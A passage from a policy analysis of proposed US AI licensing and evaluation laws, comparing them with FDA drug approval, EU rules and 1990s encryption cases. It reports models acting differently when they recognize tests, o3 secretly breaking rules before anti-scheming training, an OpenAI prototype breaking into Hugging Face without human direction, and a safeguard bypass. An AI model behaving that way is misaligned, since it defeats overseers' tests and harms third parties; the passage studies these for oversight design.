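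A separate problem is that CAISI could miss its deadlines. OpenAI's proposed federal framework would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could launch if the deadline passed first. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the strength of such a rule depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up. If the office were understaffed, models would launch before their evaluations were finished, and the review would not protect the water utility.

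### What drug approval requires

Congress has already tried automatic approval for medicines. A 1938 law let a company sell a new drug 60 days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Meanwhile, doctors in Europe and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of babies. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval, and since then companies have needed the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

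People discussing AI licensing now compare it most often to drug approval. According to Just Security, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested this spring that the government vet new models "just like an FDA drug". Sexton also mentions cars and nuclear energy. Cars are a poor example because manufacturers certify their own new cars as meeting federal safety standards, and regulators check afterward.

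The FDA requires much more evidence for drugs than anyone has proposed requiring for AI. A company tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then tells the agency that it wants to test the drug on people, which it may do after 30 days unless the FDA objects. The human trials take years and usually have three phases, starting with a few dozen volunteers and ending with hundreds or thousands of patients. To sell the drug, the company must show that it is safe for its intended use and provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works.

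The FDA then does an initial check of a new drug application, which takes up to 60 days. After that, it aims to decide within ten months, or six months for a priority application. The company has to keep waiting if the agency misses that target. If the FDA refuses approval, the company can ask for a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court.

The FDA can move faster in an emergency. In 2020, it authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine three weeks after Pfizer applied, but by then Pfizer had tested the vaccine on tens of thousands of people.

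### Lives saved and lost through delay

Economists have argued for half a century about whether the 1962 law did more good than harm. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year fell by more than half after the law, and concluded that patients lost more than they gained. Later researchers showed that the number of new drugs also fell in Britain, so the law cannot explain the whole decline.

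A 1992 law provided a better test. It let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for finishing reviews. Reviews became much faster. In a 2005 working paper, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that later proved unsafe.

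Target dates may also make approvals less safe. In a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be pulled from the market later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, reviewers under time pressure approve some drugs they would otherwise have examined longer, and a regulator with a 30-day limit on AI models should expect the same pressure.

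These studies can't be used to estimate how many deaths an AI license would prevent or cause. They do suggest that the speed of review depends heavily on staffing, which is a problem for CAISI. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and wants at least $100 million a year. The studies also bear on how officials behave. Drug regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because newspapers can name someone killed by an approved drug, while nobody can identify a patient who would have lived if a drug had arrived a year earlier. Officials who license AI models would have the same reason.

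### Where the comparison fails

A drug is a compound with a known formula. Just Security, which supports binding review, concedes that an AI model is harder to define, because its behavior changes with further training, user input and the systems it connects to. Testing a model on its own may therefore miss how it behaves when customers use it.

Developers also keep changing their models after release. If every update needed a new license, companies would put off repairs, including security repairs. The FDA handles a similar problem by requiring drug companies to get approval for major changes to an approved drug but letting them simply report minor ones. A licensing law for AI could do the same, but only if someone could distinguish major changes from minor ones. That is harder with software because a small amount of extra training can sometimes undo a safeguard.

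Frontier models' lack of a single use causes more trouble. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and risks for a particular illness, so it can accept harsh side effects in a cancer drug but not in a headache pill. A frontier model is used for homework, accounting, chemistry and hacking. An official would have to weigh the combined benefits of all these uses against the chance of a catastrophe, and two careful officials could get very different results. A law that limited the review to a few severe dangers, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, would not require this calculation.

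Models are easy to copy, which strengthens the case for checking them before release. A company that recalls a bad drug can get much of the stock back, but nobody can recall published weights. A licensing law would therefore most burden developers who publish their weights.

AI models also differ from drugs in who bears the risk. Critics of the FDA often say that a dying patient should be free to take a risk with an unapproved drug, but a town that loses its water because a stranger misused a model never agreed to any risk. Customers waiting for a new model can also usually keep using the old one, while a patient may have no alternative to a new drug.

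No test before release will find every flaw. The government had reportedly tested Fable 5 before its launch and still missed the bypass that Amazon's researchers found, so a licensing review would probably have missed it too. Sexton accepts this, writing that deeming a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact". He wants testing to continue after launch, and any decision to block or release a model to be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.

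### How much delay to expect

The government's reviews so far have been far shorter than the FDA's. The GPT-5.6 review took roughly four weeks, and even the abandoned May draft of Trump's order allowed only 90 days.

A formal license would probably take longer. OpenAI's reviewers did not have to certify that GPT-5.6 was safe, write up their reasons or prepare for a lawsuit. Sexton, who argues for mandatory review, admits that the FDA can take years to act, and decades if its rules are too strict. He cites a sunscreen ingredient that the agency approved only in June 2026, long after people in Europe and Asia had begun using it.

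The workload looks manageable if reviews stay short. At the recent pace of six new models in three months, a regulator that took 30 days to review each model would have about two under review at any time, while one that took ten months would have about 20. CAISI's record suggests that two at a time is realistic, though evaluations that can block a launch would need more staff.

The system could work worse at first than once it is established. Commerce would first have to license the verification organizations, perhaps as slowly as under the FRONTIER Act. Launches would stop if the license requirement took effect before there were enough testers, but delaying it until there were enough would leave Americans without protection. Congress could have CAISI do the first reviews itself, but would have to fund that work.

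Early access for defenders would reduce the harm from any delay. Sexton wants models released in stages, so that a water utility's engineers, for example, could use a new model to find weaknesses in their own systems while the regulator decides whether everyone else should have it.

### Large firms and industry capture

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects licensing to lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Large companies can afford lawyers and testing staff, and they may welcome rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Schiff wrote in September that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", but an economist worried about capture would see their support as a bad sign.

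OpenAI's framework would not let the testers block a model, and Anthropic's leaked draft would require the government to win in court before blocking one. Both companies seem to want rules that cover every developer but rarely block a model. That would be a different kind of regulatory capture from the kind that keeps newcomers out.

The cost of applying would matter little to most of the companies concerned, because a developer that can pay for a training run above the 10²⁶ threshold can also pay for an audit. Two details of a licensing law would pose a greater risk to small companies. If fine-tuning made a business a frontier developer, as under the U.S. Senate bill of 2024, thousands of companies that build on other people's models might need licenses. And if models with published weights had to pass review without their safeguards, companies that give their models away could find it much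 harder to get a license than companies that sell access.

The second effect is hard to avoid because the rule addresses a real danger. Congress could at least avoid the first by requiring a new license only when further training adds a dangerous ability or removes a safeguard that the license depended on.

State law adds to the cost of compliance. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño, 2026), written for Cato in October, argues that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it is unifying and preemptive. Since the MONITOR Act leaves stronger state laws in place, a developer with a federal license might still have to meet a stricter rule in California. That burden is small today, but it would grow if a state created its own license.

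### Political favoritism

Cato also fears that officials would use licenses to reward their friends and punish companies they dislike. It says that the FDA could impose extra reviews on drugs for political reasons, and that officials would be more tempted to do this with AI because a model produces speech. Sexton, on the other side of the argument, also warns that if the executive branch controls releases directly, the current administration or a later one could use that control for purposes other than safety.

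The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this worry more than theoretical. Sexton asks whether officials would have issued the June export order if the call had been about a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Licensing would give officials more chances to favor some companies over others, because every developer would need their approval for every major model. An official could hold a company back without refusing it a license. Asking for more data, as Kelsey did for good reasons, can delay a model by a month, and courts are unlikely to call such a request arbitrary.

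A deadline like the one in OpenAI's framework would stop officials from stalling, but it would also let a dangerous model through if the testers fell behind. Congress could instead require the regulator to give a written decision by the deadline, and let the developer go straight to a judge if none arrives. The judge could order a decision within days or, if the government had no evidence of danger, allow the launch. Stalling officials would then have to explain the delay in court, and a model would not reach the public just because the regulator was short of staff.

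Sexton thinks private verifiers could insulate decisions from the White House. They would help if they published their findings, since an official who rejected a model they had passed would have to explain why, but much less if the same official could revoke their licenses.

### China

A binding license raises the same fear of losing ground to China that helped stop the May draft of Trump's order, because Chinese companies could release models at home without waiting for U.S. approval.

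Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. A 30-day review is short compared with that lead, but a 90-day review would take up almost half the average gap, and a ten-month wait like the FDA's would exceed it.

Even these comparisons overstate the loss, because a review delays only a model's release, and the developer's researchers can keep working on the next model while the regulator decides. The developer does lose income and experience with customers, and over several long reviews those losses could slow its research too. A short delay might even help in one respect, because rivals cannot start training their own models on the new model's answers until they can use it.

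The Chinese models also limit what a license can achieve, because several Chinese companies publish their weights. Suppose a regulator refuses a license to an American developer whose model can shut down a water utility, and seven months later a Chinese company releases a model that can do the same. The refusal has protected the utility for seven months. That may be enough time, since the testers in the example asked for only one month to make repairs, but if the regulator does nothing to fix the utility, the refusal only postpones the attack.

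Just Security objects that a voluntary system has no way to deal with a laboratory that is reckless or controlled by a foreign adversary. A licensing law would partly address this problem. It could forbid a Chinese company from selling access to an unlicensed model in the United States, but it could hardly stop an American from downloading one.

### Whether a license would enlarge or confine executive power

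Sexton argues that the government already has a veto over new models, so mandatory review would not give it one. Hashim and colleagues similarly say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

Cato dislikes licensing far more than any of them but agrees with them about the current arrangement, which it calls "a licensing system in disguise" and in some ways worse than an open one. Cato considers the FDA's process deeply flawed, but the agency has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks, and companies can appeal. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate in private over a danger that the public learned about from the press. This comparison is in tension with Cato's warning that the FDA bends to politics, but both can be true if a formal process makes favoritism harder without preventing it. Cato wants Congress to pass a statute that covers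 only significant risks and places firm checks on regulators.

The five senators had a similar complaint. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office, asked the administration to work with Congress on a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework". It also asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days on the standards officials use when limiting access to a model.

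But the veto that exists today is narrower than the one a licensing law would create. Since export controls restrict only foreigners' access, a developer that served only Americans and had no federal contracts could probably ignore the government. Under a licensing law, that developer would have to apply for a license like everyone else, and officials could keep its model from Americans too. The MONITOR Act would therefore increase federal power over ordinary launches.

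For emergencies like the one in June, a statute could reduce that power by requiring evidence, reasons and a judge, but only if it also stopped the government from using export law for the same purpose. Suppose the regulator approves the water utility model on condition that the developer strengthens its safeguards, and the commerce secretary thinks the condition too weak. If export law still applied as before, he could take the model offline the next morning by sending an is-informed letter. The developer would then also need permission under export law, which lacks the statute's deadlines and appeals.

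The July FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this, but it covers only restrictions based on an imminent catastrophic risk. A licensing statute could go further and bar Commerce from using export controls against ordinary customers of an approved model, while still letting it block sales to foreign military and intelligence services. New evidence of danger would then go to the regulator that approved the model, and the regulator could suspend the license under the same rules it used to grant it.

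## The SAFE AI Act: government testers, binding standards and orders to change a model

The SAFE AI Act would have government employees test frontier models inside the AI companies, whereas the MONITOR Act would leave testing to private organizations. Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, wrote the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They released a discussion draft on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service.

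SAFE AI stands for Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence. The act's sponsors promise mandatory safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties, an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and due process for developers (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three main ones.

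### Evaluators inside the companies

Government evaluators would test a model before the developer released it or used it internally, so the developer could not avoid review by keeping the model private.

This rule would probably have covered the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face. A duty to test would not have prevented the break-in, which began in a test. But one OpenAI team had noticed unauthorized activity in late May, and an evaluator working in the same offices could have heard about it and asked questions in June.

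*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a separate proposal for examiners inside AI companies, points to federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants and Pentagon staff stationed in contractors' factories. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating commercial nuclear plant and moves them to another site after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect.

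Bank supervision has a less encouraging record. The Federal Reserve's own review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed in March 2023, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had found many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. Problems found by an evaluator at an AI company could also go unfixed for too long if the Commerce Department had no deadline for responding to warnings.

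The main argument for government testers is independence. Safety claims about AI still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose, according to *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) notes doubts about both the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) suggests that government testing could also be faster than building a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers.

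Evaluators need more than a place to work inside the company, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues. They would need a version of the model without safeguards, computing power to run it, and the right to choose their own tests. That access would make them a security risk, because a spy who recruited one could learn a great deal about how the company builds its models.

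### Binding standards

The draft would require models to meet safety standards set by the government, and it would let the commerce secretary block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would instead let each developer write its own safety plan.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* describes one form such standards could take. Health, energy, defense and intelligence agencies would agree on a scale of AI hazard levels, with required safeguards for each, and publish it within six months. Biology laboratories already work this way. A researcher can study seasonal flu with fairly simple precautions, while work on Ebola requires a sealed suit or cabinet and a specially built laboratory.

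An AI model that can only explain known software flaws might need little protection. One that can shut down a water utility without human help might need tested filters, identity checks on customers and stronger security for its weights. With such a standard, the developer in the earlier example would know months before Monday's launch what its model had to withstand, instead of negotiating with officials over the weekend.

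The most common objection to binding standards is that officials would end up designing the models. Officials know less about the models than the engineers do, and a method that Congress or an agency writes into a rule may be out of date within a year. Supporters can reply that a standard could specify the result and leave the method to the developer. For example, it could require that skilled attackers fail to get dangerous help from a model in 200 hours of trying.

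This reply is good but incomplete, because a test for results also affects design. American car safety rules once required airbags to protect an average-sized man without a seat belt in a 30-mile-an-hour crash. Manufacturers met the rule with airbags that inflated forcefully, which killed some children and small adults in minor crashes. Regulators relaxed the test in 1997. By the government's estimates, frontal airbags killed about 290 people in low-speed crashes through 2008, though they have saved tens of thousands. An AI standard could have a similar side effect if developers passed it by making models refuse honest requests from doctors or security engineers. The agency would need to measure how often models wrongly refuse, and it would need a quick way to correct a bad test.

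### What an order to change a model could mean

A developer whose model failed a standard would have to change the model before release. The quickest change is to restrict who can use it. In the water utility example, the developer could at first give the model only to utilities and security firms, and testers could check the list of accounts to confirm this. But restricting access makes no difference once a developer has published the weights.

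The developer could instead add safeguards, such as a filter that reads each request and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic did this in June to get Fable 5 back online, though the new filter also blocked more harmless requests. A filter takes days or weeks to build and leaves the model's abilities intact, so anyone who gets around it can use all of them.

Retraining can change the model itself, though often less than it appears to. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. One leading method left the knowledge in the network, and they recovered most of it by training the model on just 10 unrelated examples.

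O'Brien and colleagues had more success in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing texts about biological threats from the training data. The resulting models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, even with up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text. But the method requires training a new model, which takes months for a frontier model. It is also less suited to hacking than to biology, because a model has to understand how software breaks to repair it.

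An order to "remove" a model's hacking ability might therefore be impossible to obey without ruining a useful product. An order to restrict access or strengthen a filter is more realistic, and a court could tell whether the developer had obeyed it.

### Whether a tester could confirm that it worked

To check a safeguard, testers attack the model many times and count how often the safeguard fails. If they make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. So 300 failed attacks show that the rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 failed attacks. Computers can run that many short tests overnight, but not that many long hacking exercises.

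The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real attacks. Real attackers look for whatever the testers missed, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5.

Another problem is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts and prompts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

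A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 to stop secretly breaking rules, and the rate of such behavior in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the retrained model also reasoned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself lowered the rate. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

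Anthropic saw the same pattern that year in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which recognized many tests and generally behaved unusually well in them. Its responses raised the possibility that it was being tested more often than those of earlier Claude models did. All of these models were much weaker than the ones the SAFE AI Act would cover.

A test that finds a danger is still good evidence. If a model breaks into a copy of the utility's control system, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it recognized the exercise as a test. Clean results are less reliable, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. Officials would rely on clean results to confirm that a developer had obeyed an order.

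To deal with models that recognize tests, evaluators inside a company could replay real customers' tasks, which are harder to tell from normal use, or examine the network directly. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns inside Sonnet 4.5 that they linked to recognizing tests, and in some cases the model then behaved worse. Outside testers who can only send questions to a model cannot run that experiment.

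### Limits on how fast models improve

The draft's most unusual provisions concern the speed of AI development. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities improve, or on what goes into developing the models. It could also require companies to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

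The fear behind this is recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can train a more powerful successor on its own. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people expect it as soon as next summer. People might then be unable to follow what the systems were doing, let alone correct it. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also treats self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, but the SAFE AI Act is the first bill to address the pace directly.

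CAISI would have to measure growth to enforce a limit. Computing power is fairly easy to count, and evaluators inside a company could check the records. But developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount of computing, so a limit on computing power would slow progress by an uncertain amount.

Measuring capabilities is harder. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A small federal office will struggle to defend a measure in court if two leading companies cannot agree on one.

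The way CAISI wrote a limit would also affect competition. If each company could improve by only a certain amount a year over its own last model, the leading companies would stay ahead, while a single ceiling for everyone would let the others catch up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also published a five-part plan for AI legislation, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*. Executives at the leading companies may be sincerely worried, but their enthusiasm calls for some caution because some kinds of limit would also protect their position.

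Critics can fairly say that an American limit would not bind Chinese developers. A strict limit could erase the American lead of about seven months within a year. Supporters would answer that a lead is of little use if nobody can control the systems that produce it. Which side is right depends on how close AI is to improving itself, which is disputed. Congress could let CAISI impose a limit only after evaluators had found, for example, that AI was doing most of a company's research without close supervision. It could also make the limit expire unless CAISI renewed it with new evidence.

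The oversight requirement may be easier to apply. CAISI could, for example, require a person to approve each new training run, or to understand and sign off on changes to the systems that monitor other AI. "Meaningful" would still need a definition, because an engineer who clicks "approve" 1,000 times a day is not overseeing much.

### Liability for what a model does by itself

The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This provision closely fits the Hugging Face intrusion, since OpenAI says no human directed its models and Hugging Face was not its customer in the exercise.

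Under ordinary negligence law, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. That is difficult when there is little agreement about what reasonable care is and OpenAI holds most of the records. If the draft's rule applied even to careful developers, victims would not have to prove carelessness. American courts already apply this rule, called strict liability, to tiger owners, who must pay for injuries their tigers cause even if the cage was well built.

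Liability has an advantage over testing because it does not require officials to predict the danger. A developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to look for risks that the standards omit. In October, a House Democrat also proposed legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360.

But a rule about unintended actions may not help the water utility. If a criminal told the model to attack it, the criminal intended the attack and the developer did not. Congress would have to say whose intention counts. If it chose the developer's, developers could owe damages for almost any crime that someone committed with a model, which goes far beyond the rule for most other products.

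Fear of lawsuits could also lead companies to record less about their models' faults, which would make the evaluators' work harder. Congress could reduce that risk by lowering damages for faults that a company had promptly reported. A smaller developer might also be unable to pay for the harm from a disaster. Congress has dealt with that problem before by requiring nuclear plant operators to carry insurance.

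### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act already lets officials demand changes to a general-purpose AI model. Since August 2, 2025, it has required developers to document such models. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bills.

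The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then request that a developer comply with the law, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. It can also request measures to reduce a risk across the EU, but only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. A developer that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

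Before making a request, the Commission can open talks with the developer and turn the developer's offers into binding commitments. This would suit a technical problem, because the engineers would propose the fix and officials would decide whether it is enough. An American law could copy this procedure. Lutnick and Anthropic reached a similar arrangement in June, but under a threat to keep the models offline and with no published procedure.

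The Commission does not approve models before release, and it has no permanent testers inside companies. The EU act mainly covers models on the EU market, so it would not clearly have reached OpenAI's prototype either. The SAFE AI Act would go further on each of these points and on the speed of development.

Congress can learn little from Europe yet about whether such orders work, because the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

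### Whether the government could do the work

Third Way's August memo put CAISI's budget at about $15 million a year. At the recent pace of about 24 major models a year, that is roughly $625,000 per model, with nothing left for the internal models the SAFE AI Act would add.

Placing evaluators in companies would cost more. If CAISI put 10 people in each of five companies and spent $300,000 a year per person on pay, benefits and overhead, that alone would cost $15 million a year. CAISI would also need computing power for the evaluators and staff at headquarters to write the standards and defend them in court.

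The June draft of the Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That would pay for a serious program if Congress provided the money, but Congress often authorizes an amount in one law and then provides less in its yearly budget.

Pay may be a harder problem than the budget. Most federal salary scales stop at roughly $200,000 a year, while AI companies offer experienced researchers many times that. CAISI's turmoil in the fall will not help recruitment. Congress solved a similar problem in bank supervision by letting the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, set its own pay scale and get most of its money from fees on the banks. An AI regulator funded this way would not depend on the yearly budget, but it would depend on a handful of companies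 for its income. Fixed fees, owed whatever the evaluators find, would limit the influence this gives the companies.

Underfunding CAISI would be a particular problem under this bill, which relies heavily on the office's judgment. If CAISI had too few testers, developers would either wait for months or launch after a superficial check. The public might also trust a federal finding more than it deserved. These are good reasons to fund the work properly, and they also suggest starting with fewer powers. CAISI has experience testing models for hacking and biological risks, but none in deciding how fast an industry should improve.

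### The 18-month wait

The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the draft's other measures would start only after 18 months, or in July 2028 if the president signed the bill in January 2027. At the recent pace, developers would release about 36 more models in the meantime. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the draft's biggest problem.

CAISI would need time to hire staff, propose standards, and read and answer public comments. The EU began enforcing its AI Act's rules for general-purpose models two years after the act entered into force. A rushed standard could be as harmful as a late one, and a court might overturn it.

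But the delay is hard to reconcile with the reasons for the bill. If AI could be improving itself by next summer, a limit on automated research that begins in 2028 may come too late. The delay also means that for a year and a half, the secretary could halt a model but could not require anyone to submit one for testing. The evidence for an emergency order would therefore come from voluntary submissions, whistleblowers or accidents.

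Congress could start some parts much sooner. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have set up a federal testing program within 90 days, according to Biometric Update. CAISI already tests models from five companies under voluntary agreements, and a statute could require companies to give it that access within the first few months. Developers could also begin reporting incidents and following their own published safety plans at once, since neither duty depends on a new federal standard. Officials would then have a year of test results when they write the standards.

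The sponsors would need more Republican votes, since Maloy is so far the only Republican backing the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so at least four Republican senators would have to support this one. President Trump would then have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto. The draft would give broad new powers to the Commerce Department, which is part of his administration, and that might make the bill easier for Trump to accept but harder for some Democrats to support.

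## The 1990s encryption cases and constitutional limits on software review

If Congress passed one of these bills, a developer could challenge it in court by arguing that software is speech. Courts first took up that argument in the 1990s, when the US government required a license to publish encryption software on the internet. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Officials feared that foreign governments and terrorists would use it to hide from American intelligence agencies, so the State Department put encryption software on the same export list as tanks and military radar.

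### Bernstein, Karn and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper, in less than four pages of source code, and in English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a license to export any of them, and he sued in 1995.

Bernstein won 2–1 in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was controlling what the code did, whatever ideas it expressed. Fletcher answered that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this could not give officials the power to license speech. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, reasoning that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it, not discuss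 it. He would still have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work.

The court withdrew the ruling less than five months later, in September 1999, so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Because of the withdrawal, no court has to follow Fletcher's reasoning, though lawyers can still quote it. In January 2000 the government loosened its rules, letting people post publicly available encryption source code if they told officials where to find it. The rehearing never took place, and Bernstein lost in 2003 because he no longer had standing to sue.

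In 1994, Philip Karn, an engineer, asked whether he could export a book on cryptography and a diskette containing the source code printed in it. The State Department allowed him to export the book but not the diskette. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia assumed that the code was speech but ruled for the government anyway. He applied a fairly lenient test because officials wanted to keep foreign messages readable, regardless of what ideas the code expressed. Karn pointed out that foreigners could already get the same code elsewhere, but Richey refused to second-guess the president on that point. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after President Clinton had moved encryption licensing to the Commerce Department.

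Only Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor, won an appeals ruling that still stands. He wanted to post encryption code on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit's *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should consider what the code does when deciding whether the government may restrict it. The government would have to show that the danger was real and that its rule would reduce it. The judges left a lower court to decide whether the government could meet that test, because the rules had just changed.

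Hoefer writes that the debates after these lawsuits settled that the government can control code. That is true of export regulation in general, but the government changed its rules before any appeals court issued a lasting ruling on whether it could require a license to publish software.

### Prior restraint and the Freedman safeguards

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens, whereas an ordinary law punishes unlawful speech afterward. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, partly because an official who can withhold permission may never have to prove that the speech was harmful. National security can justify one, but the standard is very high. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Justice Potter Stewart said the government could block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In *Bernstein*, the government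 did not argue that its encryption rules met this standard.

Some licensing systems can be constitutional if they have the right safeguards. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required theaters to submit every film to a board of censors, and Ronald Freedman showed one without doing so. The state convicted him even though it admitted that it would have licensed the film. The Court reversed the conviction because the board had no deadline for deciding and an exhibitor who disagreed with it had to sue. In one earlier case, the first court decision alone had taken four months.

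The Court said that a censor must either issue a license or go to court within a short, fixed period. Any ban before the final ruling must be as brief as possible, the court must decide promptly, and the censor must prove that the law does not protect the film. The encryption rules failed this test in *Bernstein*. Officials had 90 days to decide, but no time limit applied if they referred an application to the president, and the rules allowed no appeal to a court.

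Measured against *Freedman*, the powers discussed in earlier sections vary widely:

| Power | Time limit on the restriction | Court review | Who must go to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export letter | None | Very limited | Developer |
| House AI Kill Switch Act | None | Yes, but with no deadline for a ruling | Developer |
| July FRONTIER Act | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | Mostly after the final order | Developer |
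| Anthropic's draft bill | No restriction before a ruling | Before an order takes effect | Government |

Only Anthropic's draft clearly has all the *Freedman* safeguards, but courts might not demand all of them. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city did not need them for park event permits, because the permits did not depend on what people planned to say. Officials still needed clear standards, and courts had to be able to review their decisions. Some justices have also said that officials need not start the lawsuit when the applicant has good reason to do so. A company with billions of dollars invested in a model would probably spend months in court over it, even though a theater owner might not do so over one film.

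### Publishing a model's weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights most resembles Bernstein, because it is releasing a file to the public. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) nevertheless concludes that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, though it probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model. People read and discuss algorithms, but they do not read the trillions of numbers in a model's weights to learn what another person thinks.

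The *Bernstein* court expressed no opinion on object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Mark and Scher, who compare model weights to object code, incorrectly say that the court refused to protect it. Their comparison is still somewhat persuasive, because Judge Fletcher relied heavily on the fact that people write source code for other people to read.

A ruling about 3D-printed guns also helps the government. New Jersey bans the distribution of certain gun-printing files to anyone who is not a licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed, a company that shares such files, argued that all computer code is speech. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, disagreed and suggested that building purely functional code may be no more expressive than building a car engine. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), the court set out a five-factor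 test for deciding when the First Amendment protects code. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) explains that Defense Distributed lost because it had not given enough facts to show that its files were expressive.

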